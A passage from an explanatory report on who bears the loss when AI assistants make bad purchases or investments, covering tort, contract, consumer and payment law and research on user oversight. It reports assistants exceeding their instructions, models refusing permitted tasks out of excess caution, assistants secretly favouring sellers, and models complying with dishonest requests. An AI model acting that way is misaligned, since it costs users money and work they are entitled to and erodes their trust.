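Courts make exceptions for some professionals. A client can sue a lawyer or an accountant for careless work that causes only financial loss, because protecting her finances is part of the job. If a court accepted that a provider was acting as Maya's agent, she could ask for the same exception.

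English law also allows some claims for pure economic loss. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency lost money after relying on a bank's favourable report about a client's finances. The House of Lords accepted that someone who takes responsibility for a statement can be liable for the financial loss it causes. The bank still won because it had given the report "without responsibility". An AI provider could point to similar wording in its terms, though a consumer can now challenge an unfair disclaimer.

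### Product liability

Under strict product liability, an injured person has to prove that a defect in the product caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. US courts haven't settled whether AI software counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's death. But someone who has lost only money usually can't bring this kind of claim, even if the software is a product.

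The new EU Product Liability Directive resolves the first problem but not the second. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. According to Coyle, it also lets courts presume in certain circumstances that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. This could help a claimant who can't inspect the model. Blycha and colleagues note that courts must take account of a product's ability to keep learning after release, so a provider can't easily excuse a defect by arguing that it appeared later.

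However, the directive compensates only for death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of personal data, not for pure economic loss. Under the directive, Maya could claim the cost of recovering family photographs that her assistant deleted, but she could claim nothing if it emptied her bank account by buying things she didn't want. A deleted file containing the only key to a cryptocurrency wallet would be a harder case, because she would have needed the destroyed data to reach her money.

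The UK hasn't adopted an equivalent. Coyle describes British strict liability as largely confined to physical goods, and it also doesn't cover pure economic loss.

A second EU proposal, the 2022 AI Liability Directive, might have done more for users like Maya. It would have made fault easier to prove in ordinary claims under national law, including claims for lost money in countries that allow them, such as France. A court could have presumed a link between a company's fault and what its AI system did. For lower-risk systems, such as a shopping assistant, it could have done so only if the claimant would otherwise find the link excessively difficult to prove. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposal because it expected no agreement, and it formally did so later that year.

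### Misrepresentation and the Air Canada chatbot

Misrepresentation is the most promising way around the limits on recovering pure economic loss. The user must show that the provider made a false statement of fact, that she reasonably relied on it, and that she lost money as a result. For negligent misrepresentation, she must also show that the provider was careless about whether the statement was true.

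Jake Moffatt won a claim of this kind against Air Canada. When his grandmother died in November 2022, he asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. The reply included a link to the airline's policy, which didn't allow refunds after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied on time, but Air Canada refused to give him the discount.

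In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a purely financial loss. The tribunal reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another.

Maya could use the same argument if she had asked her assistant whether she would have time to change planes and it had wrongly said yes. In Case A, though, the assistant bought the ticket without telling her anything about the connection, so she relied on its judgement rather than on a false statement.

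Air Canada's chatbot was also describing the airline's own policy, which the company could easily have checked, whereas an assistant's provider doesn't run the airline and may have had no better information about the connection than Maya could have found herself. Air Canada weakened its defence by mentioning its contract terms without giving the tribunal a copy. OpenAI and Anthropic would produce theirs. In any case, the tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts.

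The user would have a stronger case if the provider itself made a false statement. Courts treat vague praise such as "your brilliant personal assistant" as ordinary sales talk, but a promise to find the lowest available fare is specific enough to be false. Coyle argues that claims of neutrality can mislead customers when commercial incentives influence what the system chooses, even if nobody intended to deceive them. A court might even find fraud if the provider knew that its system predictably favoured choices that earned the provider more, though Coyle expects such cases to be rare.

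This could cover the sponsored flights in Wu and colleagues' experiment. A provider that advertised impartial advice while instructing its model to favour certain airlines would have made a false statement that could be checked. British law would also help the customer, because a company that makes a false statement to win a contract must usually prove that it had reasonable grounds for believing it.

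### Consumer protection law

Most US states let consumers sue over deceptive business practices, often without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The user still has to identify the deception and show that it cost her money. If the provider sold her a mediocre assistant but described it honestly, it may not have deceived her.

The remedy also depends on which law Maya uses. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a consumer can recover money that the company took from her, but not damages. Maya could get back her subscription fees, but not the $900, because that went to the airline. The state's Consumers Legal Remedies Act allows damages and stops companies from making customers waive its protection, though courts have disagreed about whether it covers software. EU consumers have had a right to compensation for unfair commercial practices since 2022, on conditions that each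 country sets.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive companies, but consumers can't sue under its main statute. In 2024 the FTC accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the product's limits. The FTC could use the same approach against a provider that made untested claims about its assistant's financial skill. But a 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it harder for the agency to obtain refunds for consumers.

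In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. The inquiry hasn't produced any compensation for users whose assistants lost money. A few weeks earlier, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had rejected the idea of agents that "break loose" on their own, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. He suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct the agents. He also asked whether an innocent user should be responsible when a tool behaves unexpectedly, but didn't answer.

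State governments can sue too. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks involving its models. Blycha and colleagues describe the case as a test of whether AI companies' safeguards are adequate. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety. If a court agreed, users might find it easier to show that they had relied on false assurances, but the case isn't about bad purchases or investments.

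### Blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from using one defence, that the system caused the harm autonomously. For example, a provider can't argue that the assistant chose a flight without anyone at the company being involved.

The law doesn't give Maya a new claim or change the rules on pure economic loss. She must still prove negligence, misrepresentation or some other wrong, and the provider can still argue that the loss was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that she was partly at fault. Because the law applies to anyone who "used" the AI, it could work against Maya if her assistant harmed somebody else.

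No court appears to have ruled in 2026 on whether a provider must compensate a user for a bad purchase or investment her assistant made. This may be partly because arbitration usually happens in private and the sums involved are small.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic isn't sure that its terms would protect it. *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (Reuters, September 2026) reported on the prospectus for the company's stock market debut about four weeks before the public filing. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that customers and users could bring claims over the actions of rogue agents. According to Free Press Journal, which cites Reuters, the company also said the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" against such claims.

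The public filing followed on 26 October. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). They include a warning that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

A user's lawyer could quote the passage to a judge, but it is not an admission that the caps are invalid. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly so that investors can't later complain that nobody warned them. Anthropic may also be most worried about the caps in its contracts with businesses, which could lose far more than Maya if an agent deleted their data.

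Anthropic also told investors that the law hasn't settled whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else. The answer could decide whether someone physically injured by an AI system has to prove carelessness, but it matters less to Maya, who lost only money.

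## What changes when the delegation runs for years?

A standing mandate gets riskier as it ages. Errors accumulate, the user checks less, the deadlines for disputing payments pass, and the instructions go out of date. Maya's insurance add-on in Case C cost her $40 in the first month and had cost her $1,200 by the time she noticed it. Under US law, she would probably bear the whole loss. If she had died or lost the ability to manage her affairs in the meantime, the payments might have continued without anyone's authority.

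### Small errors add up

Suppose an assistant gets 99.5% of its actions right and takes 200 actions a year, or about four a week. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 63% in the first year (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) and 95% over three years. The 0.5% error rate is an illustration, since nobody has published a real one.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for how many steps a run can last before the chance of a perfect record falls to a chosen level. If p is the chance of getting each step right and s is the chosen level, the number of steps is ln(s)/ln(p). At 99.5% accuracy, the chance of a perfect record falls to one half after about 138 actions, or a little over eight months. At 99.9%, that takes about 693 actions, or three and a half years, so small gains in accuracy matter a lot in a long delegation.

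The formula counts a single error as a failure of the whole task. This is too harsh for household chores, because a year of correctly paid bills is still useful even if the assistant also chose a bad rucksack.

Errors probably aren't independent of each other. An assistant that misreads an insurer's renewal form once will probably misread it again next year. This clustering concentrates the same number of errors among fewer users. With a 0.5% error rate and 200 actions a year, users average one error a year. If all the errors fell on a tenth of users, those users would average ten a year and the rest would have none.

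One error can also make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave AI models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as words came up. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, but Qwen3-32B, the best of the open models they tested this way, was more likely than not to have made a mistake within 15 turns. When the researchers planted mistakes in the conversation history, the models made more mistakes later. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not.

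*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that inserting blocks of text into a long task harmed the model's written count far more than its handling of each step. So a provider would do better to track a user's monthly spending with ordinary software than to rely on the model to keep the total.

Managing a household's affairs usually takes an assistant many sessions. It may start a new one for each task and rely on saved notes, so a mistake in the notes can affect every later session. The trading bot Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens after a restart because its notes didn't mention them.

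The cost of an error also depends on how long it lasts. The wrong rucksack costs money once, but Maya's insurance add-on costs $40 every month until somebody cancels it. She would have lost at most $120 if she had reviewed her bills every quarter, and at most $480 if she had reviewed them every year.

### Users check less when nothing goes wrong

Psychologists call this problem automation complacency. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people run a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions and missed some of them. The system's reliability stayed high or low throughout for some participants and switched between the two levels every 10 minutes for the others.

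After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed. But people did very well when watching for malfunctions was their only job. Maya is in the harder situation, because she uses an assistant to free her time for other things.

Most of the recent evidence on AI agents comes from programmers, who already spend much of their day approving what agents do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming assistant approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about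 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing routine approvals with that check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% within one session is a bad sign for approvals that continue for years.

People also change over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code for public software projects over seven months. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient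 in general. However, the AI-written code may have improved, which would make approving more of it reasonable. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality.

A visible failure can make people careful again, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each and an AI agent to write the code. Sometimes the agent's code had a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks, and sometimes an obvious one that failed them. When a hidden defect came straight after an obvious one, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When the agent did one task correctly in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. These numbers are small. The tasks also varied in difficulty, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

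Participants also usually didn't realize when they had checked too little. When they missed a hidden defect, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. People with more experience of AI agents did no better.

Experienced users may supervise differently, not just less. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring Agent Autonomy*, a set of notes on an Anthropic study from February 2026, reports that new users let the programming assistant run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for the most experienced. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often (about 9% compared with 5%). They seem to have moved from approving every step to stepping in when something looked wrong. This works for a programmer watching the screen, but it would not have helped Maya, because nobody watches an insurance renewal that takes a few seconds.

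*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested people without a software background on more familiar tasks. The 113 participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

One group approved or refused every action. Another first set standing rules for four kinds of action, including spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The group with standing rules blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% for the other group. They had chosen "ask" for most of their rules, and then approved most of the assistant's requests.

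One of the unwanted actions was adding $12 of travel insurance, which is close to what happened in Case C. Of the 34 people who were asked to approve every action, 12 accepted the insurance, as did 19 of the 31 who were asked about it because of rules they had set. Setting rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study didn't test this. It also lasted about 11 minutes and involved no real money, so it can't show how approval changes over years.

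Past approvals are therefore a poor guide to what someone wants. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they decide on permissions. The researchers advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because people may be approving out of habit or fatigue. If an assistant learned from Maya's last 40 approvals that she always says yes to her insurer, it could treat that as permanent permission, even if she had approved the requests only because she was tired.

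Providers could look for signs of this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests measuring whether people spend less time on each review while approving as often as before.

### The deadlines for getting money back

Under Regulation E, the US federal rule on electronic payments from bank accounts, a customer has 60 days from when the bank sends a statement to report an unauthorised transfer that appears on it. According to the rule's online text, eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, a customer who misses the deadline can be liable, with no upper limit, for unauthorised transfers made after the deadline and before she tells the bank.

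Case C shows how quickly this protection runs out. Assume for now that the $40 charges were unauthorised and that the insurer took them directly from Maya's bank account. It took the first on 15 January, and the bank sent a statement showing it on 31 January. The 60 days ended around 1 April, so they covered only the January, February and March charges. Maya noticed the problem on 20 June two years later, after the thirtieth charge.

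| Charges | Number | Amount | Who could bear them |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March of the first year | 3 | $120 | The bank |
| April of the first year to June of the third | 27 | $1,080 | Maya |

She is liable for the $1,080 only if the bank shows that the later charges would not have happened had she reported the first one in time. That should be easy here, because the bank could have blocked the insurer's next payment. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) gives a similar example with smaller amounts. A customer doesn't report an unauthorised $200 debit, and a $400 debit follows 61 days after the statement. The bank can hold the customer liable for the $400 but not the $200.

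If the insurer had charged Maya's debit card instead, she might also owe part of the first $120, because other limits of $50 and $500 can apply to card payments.

A bank can't increase a customer's liability for unauthorized transfers because she was careless. CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, the official guidance on the rule, applies this even to someone who writes her PIN on her card. But a customer who never reads her statements can lose far more than one who writes down her PIN, because she misses the deadline for reporting the transfers. The bank must extend that deadline for extenuating circumstances, such as a hospital stay or a long trip, but the guidance doesn't list trusting an assistant to handle the bills as an example.

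For credit cards, by contrast, a billing error notice must reach the issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the error, according to the CFPB. If each $40 charge counts as a separate error, Maya's notice on 20 June would be in time for the charges from April, May and June of the third year. She could then dispute those last three charges, $120 in total, whereas Regulation E would have protected the first $120. The issuer might argue that there was only one error, which first appeared on a statement more than two years earlier.

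The separate $50 cap on unauthorised credit card use doesn't depend on that 60-day notice, but leaving statements unread can weaken it too. In *Minskoff v. American Express* (1996), an assistant to a company's president ran up charges on cards she had obtained without permission. A US appeals court ruled that the cardholder's failure to examine the monthly statements could give her apparent authority for later charges. Although that assistant was a person who was stealing, a card issuer could make the same argument about a customer whose software bought something she didn't want.

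Customers in the UK and the EU have longer to report an unauthorised payment. They must do so without undue delay, and no later than 13 months after the money leaves the account. With the same dates, Maya's last 13 charges, totalling £520 or €520, would fall within the 13-month limit. Her bank could still argue that she had taken too long to report them.

### Why Maya may have authorised the charges

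These deadlines may never matter, because Maya probably authorised the charges. She set a monthly limit when she told the assistant to look after her household bills, and the $40 was within that limit. She also gave the assistant access to her account, which can make her liable even for payments that go beyond her permission.

Her best reply is that permission to manage existing bills doesn't cover buying new products. A human assistant would probably have understood that. But the bank saw only a slightly higher charge from an insurer she already used. She also received the cover, even if she never wanted it, so she would probably bear all $1,200.

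She can at least stop the next charge. Regulation E lets a customer block a regular payment by telling the bank at least three business days beforehand. She could also ask the insurer for a refund, and it might agree to a partial one to keep her as a customer.

Maya has longer to bring a claim against the provider. In California, people generally have four years to sue over a broken written contract, so she would still be in time. But Visa requires registered providers to keep the confirmation of an assistant's order available for only 120 days, and by the thirtieth month there may be no record of why the assistant accepted the add-on.

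### When the instructions go out of date

A standing mandate reflects the user's circumstances when she wrote it. If Maya is renting a flat at the time and later buys a house, the assistant could keep renewing her renter's insurance. The instruction "keep it safe" also means something different for money she will need in 20 years than for a deposit she will pay next spring.

Under the Restatement, the summary of US agency law, Tom has actual authority only if he reasonably believes, at the moment he acts, that Maya wants him to act. If he knew she was about to move, he would have to ask her before renewing the old policy. An assistant with access to her email might have the same information, but it has no legal duty to connect the move with the renewal.

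An expiry date is a simple partial solution. Visa's rules require one for instructions to registered assistants, and the sample permission in Google's payment standard ends after 12 monthly uses. Maya would then have to renew the mandate at least once a year, giving her a chance to notice the add-on. The research on approvals suggests many people would renew without reading, so the renewal screen should list new commitments and their total cost.

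### When the provider changes the assistant

The model behind an assistant can change while the user's instructions stay the same. In the mock-shop study, GPT-4.1 would pay much more than Gemini 2.5 Flash for a slightly better rating, so a provider that switched between two such models would change what Maya's assistant bought for her. The new model might be better overall, but two years of good results from the old one would be weak evidence of how the new one would handle her insurance.

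Users may have little choice about switching models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed several older models from ChatGPT. After complaints, it brought one back for paying users within days.

Providers can also change how often an assistant asks for approval. From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automated checks the default for new sessions of its programming assistant on several paid plans, and in October it announced the same default for most Claude apps. Users who had already chosen a setting kept it. According to Anthropic's figures, most people are safer with the new default. But the checks look for actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own systems, and it isn't clear that they would stop an assistant from buying a $40 add-on from a familiar insurer.

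EU consumer law limits such changes. A company can alter a continuing digital service only if the contract allows it and gives a valid reason, and the company must tell the customer clearly. If the change leaves her noticeably worse off, she can cancel without charge, but cancelling doesn't recover money the new version has already lost.

A service may also close. Intuit shut down Mint, a popular US budgeting app, in March 2024. Mint mainly showed people their finances, so their bills still got paid. If an assistant that pays bills shuts down, its users could miss a payment and lose their car insurance, as Bockhorst did in the State Farm case. Any subscriptions it had opened would continue, because those contracts are between the user and the merchants. Users could also lose the activity log, which is the easiest way to find out what they are still paying for.

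### When the user dies or loses capacity

A human agent's authority ends when the principal dies. It usually also ends when she loses mental capacity (the ability to understand decisions about her affairs), because an agent is supposed to act under the principal's control and she can no longer exercise any. Under the Restatement, Tom would lose his actual authority once he learned that Maya had died or lost capacity, although some courts have followed an older rule that it ends immediately, even if he doesn't know. Outsiders who don't know may still be able to rely on his apparent authority.

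People can prepare for incapacity by signing a durable power of attorney while they still have capacity. This document names someone to manage their affairs and remains valid if they later lose capacity. It ends at their death, when an executor takes over. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act of 2006, which most US states have adopted in some form, makes powers of attorney durable by default. The equivalent in England and Wales is a lasting power of attorney, which people must register with a public office before using it.

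Maya can't give a power of attorney to her assistant. The uniform act requires the agent to be a "person", which includes companies but not software. She could in principle name the provider, but it would have to accept the role and its fiduciary duties. Turning on a permission in the assistant's settings probably wouldn't be enough, partly because some states require witnesses or a notary.

Suppose Maya had named her brother instead. He could probably keep using the assistant to pay her bills, as long as he supervised it and took responsibility for the results. Letting it make all her financial decisions would be riskier, because under the uniform act he can delegate his authority only if the document expressly allows it.

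If Maya had named nobody, the answer would depend on what the assistant was doing. Routine payments might continue, because banks are generally protected until they learn that something has happened to the customer. Under Article 4A, for example, a customer's death doesn't cancel a wire transfer unless the bank knows about the death and has a reasonable chance to stop the payment.

New decisions, such as choosing new insurance or buying shares, are harder to justify because the assistant would have no secure legal basis for making them. If the law treated it like a human agent, its authority would have ended. If the law treated it as Maya's tool, each purchase would be her own act, but people who lack capacity can often cancel their contracts, and the dead can't make new ones. Courts don't appear to have ruled on the question.

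After Maya's death, the money would belong to her estate, and her executor would have to find the assistant and disconnect it. Most US states have a law that helps executors access a dead person's online accounts, but executors generally can't read private messages unless the person had agreed to it. It is unclear whether conversations with an assistant count as private messages. If they do, the executor might be able to see the payments but not the instructions behind them.

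Incapacity is often harder to spot than death. Dementia can affect how people handle money before anyone diagnoses it. An assistant that pays the gas bill on time could help a great deal during those years, but it could also hide the problem, because unpaid bills are one of the signs that relatives notice. If Maya became confused and told the assistant to send money to a fraudster, it might treat that as a valid instruction.

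Regulation E makes some allowance for illness. If Maya were in hospital when a statement arrived, her bank would have to extend the 60-day deadline by a reasonable period. Her brother could also report an unauthorised payment, though the bank might ask for documents showing that he was acting for her. But he would first need to know about the payment, and with a standing mandate the only notice may be an email that the assistant has already filed.

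## How else could responsibility be shared?

Most proposals would move part of the loss from the user to the provider, because the provider can prevent many errors that the user can't foresee. The case for leaving losses with users is strong for investments but weak when an assistant ignores instructions or secretly favours a seller. Bills on AI agents are pending in Congress, but the most detailed one doesn't specify who bears the loss when an assistant that isn't favouring a seller makes a mistake.

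### The case for leaving losses with users

Maya chose to use an assistant, told it what to do and would have kept any profit. If her $20,000 had grown to $26,000 in Case B, the provider would still have received only its subscription fee. It seems unfair to make a company pay for a customer's losses when it doesn't share in the profits.

Refunding losses would also encourage people to gamble, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose an assistant makes a bet with an equal chance of winning or losing $6,000. A user who bears both results gains nothing on average. If somebody else covers her losses, she gains $3,000 on average (half of $6,000), so she has a reason to ask for more bets like it.

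Users also know things that nobody else can check, such as what they wanted their assistant to buy. Someone whose assistant bought her a jacket could wear it to a wedding and then say the assistant had misunderstood her. If a provider refunded every purchase that users called a mistake, some would use what they bought and then claim their money back.

Someone has to pay for refunds. If 1 in 200 flight bookings went wrong at a cost of $900 each, refunding them would add $4.50 to the cost of every booking, before the cost of handling claims, and careful users would pay that as well as careless ones.

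Some experimental evidence suggests that people behave worse when they delegate. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), published in Nature, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, so they could earn more by lying. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75% when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to follow. When they only set the machine's goal, on a scale from accuracy to profit, 12–16% were honest. When human and AI agents received written instructions for the die-roll task, the humans carried out fully dishonest requests 42% of the time and the AI models 93%.

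The experiment is a good reason to hold users responsible for what they ask an assistant to do to other people. It is weaker evidence that users would be careless with their own money, because the participants profited from lying, while Maya gains nothing from a missed connection. A refund wouldn't get her home on time, so she would still have a reason to give clear instructions. The experiment also shows how much the interface matters, and the provider designs the interface.

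### Who can prevent each kind of error?

Making users bear a loss encourages them to be careful, but that only helps if care could have prevented it.

| Error | What the user can do | What the provider can do | What others can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant loses track of what it owns (Lobstar Wilde) | Limit how much it can send | Keep reliable records and check large transfers | A platform can hold an unusual payment |
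| The instructions leave something out (Case A) | Add the detail, if she thinks of it | Ask her, or reject impossible connections | The airline can warn buyers |
| The assistant takes unsuitable risks (Case B) | State the largest loss she can accept, and move in less money | Ask about her goals and block extreme trades | The broker can restrict risky products |
| An unwanted charge keeps renewing (Case C) | Review her bills | Ask before buying anything new | The insurer can ask her to confirm |
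| A seller's pitch sways the assistant | Very little | Test for it and correct it | The seller can stop |
| The assistant favours its provider's partners | Ask it not to, if she suspects it | Stop the favouritism | A regulator can inspect the instructions |

Users can do the most about investment risk, where the moral hazard argument is also strongest. They can do almost nothing about favouritism they don't know exists. The provider can do something about every error in the table, although it doesn't know when Maya will need her money unless she tells it.

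People sometimes blame a person who could not have prevented the error. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues found in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (2024) that observers blamed people more for an AI's mistake if those people could in theory have taken control. This held even in self-driving car crashes where there was no time to react. People also preferred to have a manual mode, though it would expose them to more blame. Maya could likewise be blamed more for having an off-switch, even if she had no reason to press it.

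*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers avoided punishment for harming others more easily if they had delegated to a machine instead of a person. This is compatible with the finding about the option to take over, because the experiment compared machines with human delegates. Neither finding shows who people think should pay when an assistant loses its user's own money.

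### Six alternatives

The table compares the main alternatives and applies each to the unusable ticket in Case A.

| Proposal | Who would pay | What would trigger payment | Maya's $900 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiduciary duties | The provider | Disloyalty or carelessness | Probably covered, if a careful booker would have checked the connection |
| Liability for the cheapest preventer | Whoever could have prevented the error at the lowest cost | A loss that was worth preventing | Probably covered by the provider |
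| Certified delegation | The party that broke its duties | Breach of a specific duty | Unclear, because the ticket met her instructions |
| Payment-company guarantee | The card issuer or network | A purchase that departs from a recorded instruction | Not covered |
| Cap on users' losses | The bank or provider, above the cap | An error as the law defines it | $850 covered under a $50 cap, if this counts as an error |
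| Compulsory insurance | The provider's insurer | Usually, the provider's legal liability | Covered only if the provider is liable |

### Fiduciary duties for providers

Stanford HAI proposes classifying both the model maker and the provider as fiduciaries, especially when the stakes are high. Both would have to act in the user's best interests within the task she delegated, without undisclosed conflicts of interest.

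Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has drafted a bill with similar duties. The June discussion draft, Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would forbid an assistant from benefiting at the user's expense or causing her reasonably foreseeable harm. The assistant would also have to follow her "directions or reasonable expectations" and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. That wording could help Maya in Case A, because she could reasonably expect a ticket she could use. A provider couldn't remove these duties in its terms of service, so the clauses that make users responsible for everything an assistant does would protect the provider much less.

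Tech Policy Press calls the bill's targets "double agents", assistants that a large platform offers to its customers but runs for its own benefit. If an Amazon customer shopped through Alexa, for example, the bill would require Alexa to put the customer's interests before Amazon's.

Warner introduced the bill on 21 July. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that it doesn't allocate losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an assistant acts without authorisation. The law firm gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive booking than they expected.

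The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce the duties. The draft would treat a violation as a breach of an FTC rule, and the existing FTC Act lets the agency seek refunds and damages for consumers in such cases. Users might therefore get money back, but only if the agency took up their case. The draft also holds the provider responsible for its assistants' violations when they form "a pattern or practice", which probably excludes a single bad ticket but might include thousands.

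The draft counts people who run their own assistants as providers, which has the odd result that Nik Pash would have owed himself a duty of care.

The main objection is that loyalty is hard to define and test. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* tried to measure it with 47 scenarios based on agents' legal duties. One failure was excessive caution, where the model refused permitted tasks because it was unsure of its authority. A provider that feared lawsuits might make this worse by having its assistant ask permission for everything, and users would then stop reading the requests. The project warns that its pass rates apply only to those 47 scenarios.

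Fiduciary duties could also make assistants more expensive. Davis Wright Tremaine expects these duties to push providers away from advertising and towards subscriptions or flat fees. People who can't afford a subscription might lose access to a free assistant, though advertising gives the provider of a free assistant a reason to steer users towards advertisers.

### Liability for whoever can prevent the error most cheaply

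The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to prevent accidents when prevention costs less than the accidents would, and to accept the cost of the rest.

Suppose an assistant books 100,000 flights a year and 1 in 200 has an impossible connection. At $900 each, the 500 bad tickets cost $450,000. Users could prevent this by taking five minutes to check each itinerary, which adds up to about 8,300 hours, or $167,000 at $20 an hour. The provider could instead spend perhaps $50,000 writing a rule that rejects such connections. These figures are invented, but the provider would need to write the rule only once, while users would have to check every booking.

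In Case B, the easiest precaution might be for Maya to type "don't lose more than 5%". But the provider could make her more likely to do this by asking every new investor for a limit, so it isn't obvious which of them should pay for the loss if she didn't set a limit and the provider didn't ask for one.

Some officials and consumer advocates support similar rules. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that an enforcement attorney from New York told a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. For financial services, Consumer Reports wants the company that deploys an AI system to be responsible for harm even if another company built it. It also suggests letting consumers sue. Users then wouldn't have to work out whether the provider or the model maker caused the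 error.

Applying the principle case by case would be expensive. An expert report on who could most cheaply have prevented a bad booking might cost more than the ticket, so lawmakers would probably need fixed rules that are right most of the time. For example, the provider could pay for purchases outside the user's recorded limits, while the user bore ordinary market losses on investments that suited her stated goals. Some participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's 2025 symposium doubted that regulators could produce the best behaviour by shifting liability, even with rules like these.

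### Certified delegation

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) starts with the different problem of whether a platform should be able to block a customer's assistant. It models a bargain between a user, a provider and a platform, in which each invests before knowing how the gains will be divided.

If a platform can block any assistant, users and providers invest too little, because it could later shut them out or demand a share of the benefits. But providers invest too little in safety if users have an absolute right to connect assistants, since other people bear some of the harm. As a compromise, Zhang and Xu propose protecting only certified assistants. A platform couldn't refuse a certified assistant just for being automated, but it could still block assistants that had failed certification or broken the rules.

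They then suggest how to divide responsibility:

- The provider would answer for actions outside the user's instructions, unsafe automation under its control, missing logs and misleading claims about compliance.
- The platform would answer for carelessness in its own login and security systems, and for blocking certified assistants without good reason.
- The account holder would answer for fraudulent instructions, for deliberately authorising a malicious assistant, and for knowingly overriding required warnings.
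- The certifier would answer for corrupt or grossly negligent reviews.

This is much better for users than current contracts, because an honest user who gives a vague instruction isn't on the list. But it is unclear who would pay for Maya's ticket, which was within her instructions. She would have to argue that buying it without checking the connection was unsafe automation. The word "knowingly" also matters a great deal, because people often approve warnings without reading them.

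Assistants would be certified for specific tasks, so one certified to compare products wouldn't automatically be allowed to pay for them. Providers of high-risk assistants might have to buy insurance or post a bond, which would leave money for users if the company failed.

Zhang and Xu acknowledge that certification could be too lax or out of date, or so strict that small companies can't compete. Large companies might also gain influence over the certifiers. Their simulations use illustrative numbers, and their model doesn't lead to one liability rule. The list of duties is therefore a sensible suggestion, but the mathematics doesn't prove it is the best one.

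Certification can also protect providers against complaints from their users. Under Warner's draft, the FTC would presume that a certified provider had met its duties unless someone showed otherwise. If the certifier tested only whether assistants kept to their budgets, that presumption could make it harder to challenge a bad choice that stayed within budget.

### Guarantees by payment companies

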